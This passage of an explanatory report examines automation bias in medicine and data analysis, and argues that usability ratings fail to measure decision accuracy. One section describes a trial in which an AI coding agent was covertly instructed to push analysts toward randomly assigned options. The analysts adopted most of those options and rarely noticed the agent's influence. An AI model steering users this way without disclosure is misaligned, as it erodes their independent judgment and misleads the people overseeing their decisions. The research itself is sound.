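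These percentages convert directly into *w*, the share of right advice rejected, and *k*. The very experienced readers rejected about 18% of right suggestions and corrected about 46% of wrong ones. Over the 40 test cases, 70% of which had right suggestions, they would have scored about 71%, one point more than someone who accepted every suggestion. The inexperienced readers would have scored about 62%. So even the best group gained almost nothing by using its own judgment, as much because it rejected right suggestions as because it accepted wrong ones.

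The experiment shows convincingly that wrong suggestions can sway radiologists at every level of experience, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, an error rate that would make an AI far worse than those in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers also includes any gain from the correct suggestions.

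In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the English breast-screening service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The additional misses were omission errors. The exact figures deserve little weight because there were so few readers and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, but comparing aided with unaided reading is the right way to measure harm.

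Language models give longer advice and include reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases.

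Three physicians who didn't know which group was which then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

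If scores fell only on the three altered cases, the loss on each was about twice the average, or 28 points in the overall score. The drop occurred even though consulting the AI was voluntary. The study had no group without AI advice, so the 28 points again include both the harm from wrong advice and the lost benefit of correct advice.

### Wrong advice or automated advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not an effect specific to automation. A physician who read the same false diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter might do just as badly. The trial can't rule this out because all participants got their advice from the same kind of source.

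A control group that received the same flawed text under a human expert's name would largely show whether automation explains the physicians' errors. If physicians did equally badly in both groups, their errors could be explained without reference to automation. If they did worse when they believed the text came from an AI, automation would explain the difference. A third group, working without advice, would show how much harm the wrong advice did in total.

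Sánchez reports an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Older evidence suggests that experts can also be misled without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties whose listing prices the researchers had manipulated. Agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience anchored on those prices as heavily as students did but, unlike the students, largely denied being influenced.

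So the objection looks right about much of the effect. But an experiment that keeps the text the same and changes only the name above it tests only what people believe about the source. Unlike a colleague, an AI answers every case within seconds, often in fluent prose, and the user may have seen it be right a hundred times that week. The experiment leaves out these differences, which could well make people check less.

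The objection matters for design even though the patient's outcome is the same under either explanation. If physicians accept wrong advice from any source that seems competent, reminding them that the advice came from a computer should help little, and making the advice easier to check should help more.

### When people see how the advice turned out

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether people drop bad advice once they see its results, in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician decided whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease, and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the drug actually had the same effect in both groups.

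In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave it to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. At those rates, withholding the drug prevented between six and seven recoveries among the 30 "low" patients and fewer than two among the "high" ones. When asked afterwards to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups, the physicians gave averages of 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones.

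In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of "high" patients and 37% of "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The physicians' own choices made it harder for them to see that the drug did not help the "high" patients. A physician who treated 78% of these patients would typically see about 16 recover with the drug and four or five without it. The drug would seem to work unless the physician also counted the patients who did not recover and compared the recovery rates.

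It would be harsh to call all of this bias, because a physician who began by trusting the label had little solid evidence against it. With the numbers treated in the first experiment, chance alone would make recovery rates in the two groups differ by 14 points or more for about a third of physicians. Nobody saw patients without labels, so the experiments can't show how much the AI contributed to the belief that a useless drug worked. They do show that the label itself moved the ratings by about 20 points.

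Vinas and colleagues are cautious about extending this to clinics, where doctors know the disease and the patient's history. They hadn't told participants whether the AI had been validated, and most may have assumed it had. Still, a hospital can't rely on outcomes to correct a faulty system. Outcomes often appear months later, when a different doctor is seeing the patient, and no one can observe whether a treatment would have helped patients who never received it.

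In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels measurably more often. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have been a poor way to identify physicians at risk of following wrong advice.

### Numbers and deadlines

Much clinical advice is an estimate, so people can follow it partway. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, after a two-week break, with predictions from a real AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half the images had a time limit. An earlier report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), describes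 the participants as unpaid pathologists, residents and non-physician pathology staff from the researchers' network.

Estimates improved overall with the AI. To count harmful changes, the researchers used a threshold of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. They counted cases where the expert's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold without the AI, but moved to the wrong side after the AI gave an estimate on the wrong side. They found 38 such cases among 560 AI-assisted estimates and reported an automation bias rate of 7%.

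That 7% is the share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so it doesn't measure how often experts followed wrong advice. If the AI had been wrong on five of the 20 images, for example, experts would have received wrong advice 140 times, and the 38 harmful changes would be 27% of those cases. Rosbach and colleagues cite rates of 6% to 11% from other medical fields, but such rates are comparable only if they are percentages of the same thing.

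Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate a percentage twice, weeks apart, rarely give the same number, so an estimate near the 25% threshold can easily cross it. A second unaided round would have shown how often that happens.

For numerical advice there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I)/(A − I)

*I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. A pathologist who first says 20%, sees the AI say 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The pathology team used a related statistical model to infer how much the initial estimate and the AI's prediction each contributed to the final answer. The two contributed nearly equally.

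Equal weighting isn't obviously a mistake, though the team calls it a moderate anchoring effect. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible, and the team itself reports that people on average move only about 30% of the way towards advice. But the experts gave the AI considerable weight on images where it deserved little. A single average weight can't show whether they relied on the AI more when it was right.

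Time pressure made the harmful changes worse, leaving estimates further from the truth, but did not make them more frequent. Experts also gave the AI's prediction more weight when they were short of time. Some earlier experiments likewise found more reliance under time pressure, but others found less. Evaluators can't safely assume either effect, so a test at a leisurely pace may be a poor guide to how an interface will work in a busy clinic. They also need to measure the size of errors, because a count alone would not have shown that the errors in this experiment grew larger.

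### When neither answer is wrong

All these studies depend on knowing the right answer. Many professional decisions have no right answer, or several that a competent person could defend. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such decisions in a randomized trial, published in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming and data analysis.

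Participants had to evaluate an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offered its members, and then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions this required and the two defensible options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
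| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it to all farms |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly pointed against it. The analysts didn't know about any of this.

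Overreliance, *w* and *k* have no meaning here because neither option is wrong. Deference can still be measured because a coin flip determined the agent's lean, so an analyst who decides independently will match it half the time on average. On the four analytical decisions, the analysts matched it 86% of the time. If they simply followed the lean on some share *s* of the decisions and made the rest without regard to it, the match rate would be *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Setting this equal to 86% gives *s* = 72%. The paper reports the same effect as a change of 72 percentage points in the probability of choosing a given option when the agent's lean was switched.

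Many analysts probably had no opinion of their own to give up. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 points more often than when it agreed.

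The agent's lean had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Each analyst made four analytical choices but only one recommendation, so the estimate for the recommendation is less certain. The recommendation was also less open than the other choices, because by then the analysts had an estimate of the service's effect and the cooperative's board had said it wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

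But the analysts' own estimates depended on the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four analytical leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The prediction was fitted to only 50 people, so it would probably be less accurate for others. Even so, an evaluator who examined only the final decision would have seen a weak, uncertain effect and missed how the agent influenced that decision. If a caseworker's AI agent chooses which records to compare and which period to count, evaluators should test those steps.

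When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may still have been aware of its influence, since people who find an argument convincing usually repeat it without naming its source, and the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Either way, someone reading the justifications would have had little chance of noticing how much the agent had contributed, which is a problem for any organization that treats written justifications as evidence of independent judgment.

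The agent also brought benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Median working time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. An organization that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would probably get worse analyses.

The 86% comes from one task with synthetic data and an agent instructed to take sides. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. An agent without such instructions might argue less one-sidedly, but it would hardly be neutral. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent with no assigned lean, it chose the same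 five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, then, the agent would lean much the same way for everyone, and ten analysts who consulted it might agree without having judged independently.

### What expertise and training protect against

Experience helped in several of the medical studies. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as inexperienced ones. The pathologists with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so confidence reported after seeing its answer is not a sign of independence. In the autism experiment, when the software was wrong, trainees got none of the cases right and fully trained clinicians got 66.67% right. Judging from the published percentages, these were none of four decisions and four of six,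 far too few to support a general claim.

In two other studies, experience made no visible difference. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians followed the false labels much as members of the public had in an earlier experiment. In the Anthropic trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the influence of the agent's lean.

The most likely explanation is that expertise protects people when it gives them their own way to check the particular answer. An experienced radiologist can look at the breast tissue and see that a category doesn't fit. A physician treating an invented disease has no such knowledge, and a statistician choosing between two respectable methods finds nothing wrong with either. If so, evaluators who ask whether reviewers are qualified should also ask whether the interface gives them something they are qualified to check.

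Wrong advice can also cause more errors among skilled people, because they would have got more cases right on their own. According to The Transmitter, when 50 professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without an older computer-aided detection tool, the six most skilled were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers with it. Six readers are too few to prove much, but the result is a reason to test senior staff too.

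Checking takes time as well. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals using an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinized the agent's output. They also completed less of the task, so an employer who measured only the amount completed would penalize them.

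There is less evidence on training. The physicians in the faulty-advice trial had all taken the 20-hour course and still did worse when the advice was wrong, so this kind of training does not fully prevent the problem. But the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether physicians would have done even worse without the course. A useful trial would randomly assign physicians to training and check whether the trained ones simply reject more advice, right or wrong.

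Laboratory tests may exaggerate all these effects if they use long runs of similar cases, because a person who has accepted 30 suggestions in a row may accept the next out of boredom or habit. This may have affected the results of Skitka's flight simulation, which had 100 events, and the drug experiments, which had 60 near-identical patients. But wrong advice still did harm in the faulty-advice trial, which used only six cases, all different, and allowed several minutes' thought for each, so long runs can't be the whole explanation. Long runs are also part of the job in screening, where a reader may see hundreds of normal images in a row, so a short, varied test could underestimate the problem there. The number and variety of cases in a test should resemble a working day in the setting where people will use the interface.

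## Comparing usability scores with decision accuracy

A few users can fill in a usability questionnaire in an afternoon, but testing how experts respond to wrong advice takes planning, a set of cases with known answers and hours of the experts' time. Suppliers are therefore more likely to have a usability score than results from a decision test, and buyers have to work out what, if anything, they can infer about decisions from the score.

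### What the usual measures record

The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke published in 1996, has ten statements that users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements, such as "I think that I would like to use this system frequently", are favourable, and even-numbered ones are unfavourable. To calculate the score, the evaluator subtracts 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtracts each even-numbered answer from 5, adds up the ten results and multiplies the total by 2.5. A user who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gets 3 points on each, or 30 in all, for a SUS score of 75. The score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage, and evaluators usually treat about 68 as average.

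None of the ten statements is about whether the user reached the right answer. One is about whether the user felt confident using the system, so an interface that makes users more confident could score higher even if it leads them to make more wrong decisions.

Usability tests also tend to be small. *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) analysed data from 90 tests of products such as printers, websites and accounting software, with a median of ten users per test. Suppose ten clinicians give a tool an average SUS of 82, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The true average could plausibly lie anywhere from about 68 to 96, or from ordinary to nearly perfect. Testing ten users is often enough to discover that people can't find the override button, but not to estimate the average score precisely.

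Usability testers commonly measure effectiveness by completion rate, the share of tasks that users finish successfully. This works well for the tasks in Sauro and Lewis's data, such as creating an expense report, because anyone can see whether the report exists. In a diagnostic viewer, a tester who doesn't know the correct diagnosis can only check whether the radiologist submitted one, not whether it was correct.

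The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) came out of aviation research and measures workload. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. In the original version, they also compare the six scales in pairs to show which mattered most, and the evaluator weights the ratings accordingly. Many researchers now skip the weighting and average the six ratings, a version known as Raw TLX. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) uses Raw TLX but cites critics who say researchers apply the index to modern digital systems without being clear about what it measures.

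A workload score may be low because the interface spared people a tedious search or because they stopped checking the AI's answers. The index can't distinguish between these causes, and its only performance item is a self-rating. Self-ratings may also miss an aid's effect entirely, as the effort ratings of Skitka's students did.

Task time is ambiguous in the same way, as the faster reading of "normal" examinations in the German study showed. Trust ratings have a different problem, because the right level of trust depends on the AI's accuracy. An average rating of 6 out of 7 might be reasonable for an AI that is right 99% of the time but too high for one that is right 70% of the time.

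### How closely the measures agree

A questionnaire could replace a decision test if people reliably performed best with the systems they liked best. Researchers have argued about whether they do since the 1990s. Nielsen and Levy compared the results of 57 studies and found that in about three quarters of them, users preferred the system they performed best with. Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) examined one experiment and a selection of conference papers and found no correlation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. They recommended measuring all three.

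Both analyses had limited data. To improve on them in their 2007 paper, *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law asked the researchers behind 386 studies for their raw data and obtained usable data from 73. In the 39 studies that measured both effectiveness and satisfaction, the average correlation (r) was 0.164 (95% confidence interval 0.102 to 0.226), so the two measures shared less than 3% of their variation (r²). The correlation was 0.247 between effectiveness and efficiency and 0.196 between efficiency and satisfaction.

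The correlation between effectiveness and satisfaction was weak, but it was positive in 86% of the studies. In studies that recorded which interface people preferred, error rates were about 13% with the preferred interface and 18% with the other. Preference was related to errors, but far too weakly to predict how well a particular person would do.

People's ratings of their own accuracy were hardly better at predicting measured effectiveness. Across the six studies that collected these ratings, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.80, with an average of 0.22 that Hornbæk and Law could not distinguish from zero. Asking clinicians whether a tool helped them decide correctly is therefore a poor way to find out whether it did.

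Sauro and Lewis replied that results differ in the tests that companies run on their products. They had 97 datasets from those 90 tests, covering more than 2,000 users. Some tests collected a rating after each task, some ended with a questionnaire such as the SUS, and some did both. The table gives the correlations between satisfaction and performance, with signs set so that a positive number means more satisfied people performed better.

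| Performance measure | Rating after each task (Sauro and Lewis) | Rating at the end of the test (Sauro and Lewis) | Satisfaction questionnaires (Hornbæk and Law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 0.51 | 0.24 | not given |
| Making few errors | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Working quickly | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The timing of the ratings explains much of the disagreement. Someone who has just failed to file an expense report will probably give that task a low rating. Sauro and Lewis suggest that at the end of a session, people also draw on past experience of the product, the brand and its customer support. Their end-of-test correlations are close to those of Hornbæk and Law, so the two teams hardly disagree about questionnaires like the SUS, which people fill in once at the end.

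The type of error matters too. Hornbæk and Law separated errors in the outcome, such as a new bug in a piece of code, from errors along the way, such as clicking on the wrong object. Errors along the way had a correlation of 0.441 with efficiency, compared with only 0.155 for errors in the outcome. Sauro and Lewis, whose data combined both types, observe that errors along the way are much more common in ordinary usability tests. They add that users may not notice errors in the outcome, which would weaken any link with satisfaction.

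The method of calculation also accounts for some of the gap. Sauro and Lewis found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings and completion when they first averaged each task over all its users, but 0.42 when they used each person's result on each task. Averaging removes the differences between individuals and leaves those between tasks, and people tend to both fail hard tasks and find them annoying.

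Accepting a wrong recommendation from an AI is an error in the outcome, and the person who makes it usually doesn't know it. No failed click or error message frustrates them, and they may finish the case faster than usual. The correlation between satisfaction and accuracy in AI-assisted decisions is therefore probably closer to Hornbæk and Law's figure than to the 0.51 for ratings after each task. It could even be negative if people enjoy not having to check the AI's recommendations.

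These correlations are also hard for buyers to use, because in nearly all of Sauro and Lewis's tests, one group of users tried one product. The correlations show that users who did better with a product tended to rate it higher, but not that the higher-rated of two products leads to better performance. A hospital choosing between two viewers needs to know whether the better-rated one leads to better decisions. Nielsen and Levy's comparison is closer to what the hospital needs, and in about a quarter of their studies preference didn't match performance.

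Sauro and Lewis favour combining several measures into a single score when someone has to choose one product. Among the 325 users with data on all five of their measures, a single score would have kept about 54% of the variation in those measures. But they also found that the measures fell into an objective group and a subjective group. End-of-test satisfaction had a loading, or strength of association, of 0.76 on the subjective factor and 0.15 on the objective one. Hornbæk and Law object that a single score loses important information. Their objection seems decisive for high-stakes systems, because a pleasant interface can offset wrong decisions in a combined score.

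### Ratings of AI advice

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) extended the warning to AI systems that explain their answers. A proxy task replaces the real decision with something easier to test, such as predicting what the AI will answer. A radiologist might correctly predict that an AI will mark a shadow as suspicious without knowing whether the shadow is a tumour. Ratings of trust and preference are even easier to collect, but they are even less direct measures of decision quality.

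In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested how closely people's preferences match the help they get. They asked 98 online participants to judge whether 40 factual claims were true. After a first answer, participants could ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time, and then revise their answer. The advice came in eight styles, with five claims for each. On average, participants judged 56% of claims correctly before advice and 72% after it.

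The style participants liked most, which they described as quick and uncomplicated, surrounded the relevant facts with distracting ones. It raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, a gain that could be due to chance (p = 0.088). A style that used step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 22 points, and a direct style that simply stated the key fact also clearly improved accuracy, but both finished in the middle of the preference ranking.

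Ease-of-use ratings were also an unreliable guide to decision accuracy. Participants rated the direct style the easiest to use, which fits its good results, but they gave similarly high ratings to a style that left out the key fact. For the claim that Martin Van Buren was the tenth US president, advice in this style gave his years in office, 1837 to 1841, but omitted that he was the eighth president.

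Confidence rose with all eight styles, including one that asked probing questions and did not improve accuracy. That style also took 18 seconds longer per claim than the direct one. An evaluator who treated confidence or time as a sign of careful thought would have misjudged the probing style.

The experiment is better evidence that preference and accuracy can diverge than that any particular style is best. Each style had its own five claims, so its results may partly reflect those claims. Also, 26 of the 40 claims were false, so a style that made people more doubtful would have raised accuracy by changing their decision criterion (c), even if their sensitivity (d') stayed the same. On the other hand, participants learned after every claim whether they had been right, which clinicians seldom do. If people don't prefer the most helpful advice even when they get immediate feedback, they are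 unlikely to prefer it without feedback.

Figliè and colleagues compared a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4o with a conventional dashboard that used the same data. They gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries three increasingly difficult tasks about a simulated factory. About half the managers used the chatbot, and the rest used the dashboard. After each task, they filled in the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire.

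| | Chatbot | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the easiest task (0 to 1) | 0.933 | 0.857 |
| Accuracy on the middle task | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Accuracy on the hardest task | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Average accuracy | 0.756 | 0.730 |
| Average time per task | 214 seconds | 222 seconds |

Chatbot users reported a clearly lower workload than dashboard users, but the differences in average accuracy and time could easily be due to chance. On the hardest task, chatbot users were, if anything, slightly less accurate, yet they still reported less workload. Estimates by Figliè and colleagues show that the workload advantage shrank by more than half as tasks grew harder but remained, although their discussion says it disappeared. A company choosing on workload alone would pick the chatbot for every task, but the accuracy results supported that choice only for the easiest.

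All the managers did the tasks in the same order, so practice may have affected the comparison between easy and hard tasks. The experiment also didn't measure whether they accepted wrong answers from the chatbot. The results show that an interface can feel easier to use without improving decisions, but not whether it felt easier because the managers checked less.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, recorded what happened when the AI was wrong. They asked 108 people without medical expertise in diabetes to choose which of two meals would better keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable, 20 times each. Participants chose first on their own, then after seeing the AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of six kinds of extra support, such as a written explanation, a confidence level or a set of questions to think about.

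The AI was right in 1,674 of the 2,160 decisions, or 77.5%. Chen and colleagues don't label the rows and columns of their results as before and after, but only one reading fits their conclusions. On that reading, participants had first chosen correctly in 203 of the cases where the AI was wrong, and they abandoned the right answer in 94 of them. Where the AI was right, participants had first chosen wrongly in 481 cases, and they gave up the wrong answer in 200 of them. These counts give a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 54% and a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 42%. Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, 10 points below the 77.5% participants would have reached by accepting every suggestion.

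Participants gave up nearly half of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, yet they were fairly satisfied at the end, with average ratings between 4.9 and 5.8 out of 7 with each of the six kinds of support. An evaluator could not have detected the abandoned answers from those ratings.

Chen and colleagues also report how ratings changed between questionnaires given before and after the experiment, but these changes are hard to interpret. The first questionnaire asked about AI tools that participants already used, such as ChatGPT, and the second asked about the AI in the experiment, so the changes compare different products. On the question about complexity, 1 meant "very complex" and 7 meant "very simple", yet Chen and colleagues describe a rise from 5.1 to 5.8 as an increase in complexity. Unless they reversed the scores first, which they don't mention, participants found the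 AI in the experiment simpler than the tools they already used. Anyone relying on a supplier's ratings needs to see the exact questions and the direction of each scale to interpret them.

People can also prefer an AI partner for reasons other than performance. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people play a target-catching game with different AI partners. Neither the player's score nor the partner's predicted which partner people preferred, but people tended to choose partners whose scores were close to their own. None of these experiments involved clinicians, who may be better at judging whether a tool helps them but get less feedback on whether it did.

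### Two interfaces and 1,000 cases

In an invented example, a hospital is choosing between two interfaces to the same AI for a decision with two options. Interface A has a SUS score of 85 and interface B has a score of 68. In a test, people using A make the correct decision in 98% of cases where the AI is right and 30% of cases where it is wrong. With B, the figures are 95% and 60%.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
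|---|---|---|
| SUS | 85 | 68 |
| **AI right in 900 of 1,000 cases** | | |
| Correct decisions | 882 + 30 = 912 | 855 + 60 = 915 |
| AI errors accepted | 70 | 40 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 | 45 |
| **AI right in 800 of 1,000 cases** | | |
| Correct decisions | 784 + 60 = 844 | 760 + 120 = 880 |
| AI errors accepted | 140 | 80 |
| Right answers rejected | 16 | 40 |

When the AI is right in 900 cases, A's users accept 70 of its errors and B's users accept 40, but B's users also reject 27 more right answers. Total accuracy is therefore almost the same, and a hospital that knew only the totals and the SUS scores would sensibly buy A. If accepting an error sends a cancer patient home and rejecting a right answer leads to an unnecessary scan, B is much safer, though A would be if the harms were reversed.

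When the AI is right in only 800 cases, users make 36 more correct decisions with B than with A. The drop in the AI's accuracy reduces the number of correct decisions by 68 with A and by 35 with B. This matters because an AI may well perform worse at a new hospital than it did in the supplier's tests, and A's users would catch fewer of the extra errors.

A more accurate AI reverses the result. A's users do 3 percentage points better when the AI is right and 30 points worse when it is wrong, so the interfaces tie when the AI gives 10 right answers for every wrong one, an accuracy of about 91%. If the AI were right in 950 cases, A would lead by 13 or 14 correct decisions. Both SUS scores might stay the same, because the questionnaire has no question about the AI's accuracy.

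Total accuracy is also an inefficient way to tell the interfaces apart. A hospital would need roughly 138,000 decisions with each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 91.2% and 91.5%. To detect the difference between 30% and 60% when the advice is wrong, it would need about 42 such decisions with each interface, or somewhat more if a few people made most of them. Even the 17-point gap in SUS could be due to chance, with ten users per interface and a standard deviation of 20 points.

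B's lower usability is still a disadvantage. If it adds 20 seconds to each case, 1,000 cases take about five and a half hours longer. A hospital might accept the extra time to avoid 30 missed cancers, but not to avoid 30 misfiled letters.

### When to use a usability score, and what to report with it

A usability score is most informative about problems that users can notice. Clinicians will probably report opening the wrong patient's record, failing to find the override control or needing four clicks to enlarge an image, and a low score gives the designer a reason to investigate. Poor usability can also keep people from using a tool at all, in which case its accuracy hardly matters. If two interfaces lead to equally good decisions, both when the AI's advice is right and when it is wrong, a hospital should choose the one that people find easier to use.

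A usability score is likely to mislead when users can't tell whether the advice was right, especially if the designer made the interface easier by removing steps in which people weigh the evidence. Removing a duplicate login makes work easier without affecting judgment. Replacing an image with a one-line verdict and an "accept" button also makes work easier, but users can no longer check the verdict against the image. Users may well welcome both changes, and may resent a step that makes them think before accepting an answer.

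A report on a high-stakes interface should therefore give these results alongside the usability score:

- the accuracy of final decisions when the AI is right and when it is wrong, as separate figures, and the accuracy of the AI alone and the person alone on the same cases;
- the number of AI errors accepted and right answers rejected per 1,000 cases, calculated for the AI's expected accuracy and for a lower one;
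- the time per case with right and with wrong advice, since people who spend no longer on wrong advice may not be noticing anything amiss;
- people's confidence in their correct and their incorrect decisions;
- the number of users, their experience, and the exact wording of any questions that the evaluator wrote.

Decision accuracy also has a weakness, because it depends on which answers are counted as correct. Chen and colleagues determined the correct choice with a formula based largely on each meal's shares of protein and fat, and a dietitian might disagree with some of the results. In medicine, a biopsy gives a more reliable answer than a panel's opinion, so the report should also state where the correct answers came from.

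Ratings of workload and ease are more useful if people give them after each case as well as at the end. Sauro and Lewis point out that a single question can be enough, so this need not add much time. The evaluator can then check whether people found the cases they got wrong harder than the ones they got right. If people rate both equally easy, the evaluator can't rely on them to ask for help when they need it.

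## Choosing what to show: a recommendation, an explanation or the evidence

When a test shows that people accept too many wrong answers, a designer can start by changing what the screen shows. Suppose a dermatologist is looking at a photograph of a mark on a patient's back, and an AI has analysed the same photograph. The interface could take one of these forms:

- It gives a bare answer, such as "basal cell carcinoma", a common skin cancer.
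- It gives the answer with reasons, either in words or as a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the AI.
- It gives no answer, but lets the dermatologist pick a possible diagnosis and see the evidence for and against it.

An answer alone and an answer with reasons are both recommendation-driven support, because the AI proposes an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Tools that help a dermatologist weigh the evidence for several diagnoses are hypothesis-driven support.

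*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues for hypothesis-driven support and sketches how it might help a dermatologist diagnose a skin lesion. The screen highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage. If the dermatologist selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The dermatologist can then do the same for melanoma before making the diagnosis.

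### Miller's argument

Miller compares the two kinds of support to two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster always says what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, and tells you what speaks for and against it. At a talk, only three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster. (That is a weak argument by itself, since people often don't do best with the system they prefer.)

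The more serious argument against giving a recommendation with an explanation is that it doesn't match how people reach a diagnosis. They notice something that needs explaining, think of possible causes, look for evidence for and against each one, and settle on the cause that fits best. A recommendation with an explanation gives them the separate task of working out why the AI chose its answer. It also usually presents only the case for that answer and against the others. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma learns why the AI rejected it, but not what evidence supports it.

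Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one explanation did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This supports showing contrary evidence on the screen. It also suggests that an early answer does little harm to someone who then tests it, though these trainees were testing their own idea, not a machine's.

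Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more mental effort. The proposal is for medium- or high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in very large numbers.

Narrowing seven diagnoses to three is already a kind of advice. If the tool leaves out the right one, the dermatologist may make an omission error by never considering it.

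### Evidence without an answer

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into a working method. For each finding *x* and hypothesis *h*, their software calculates:

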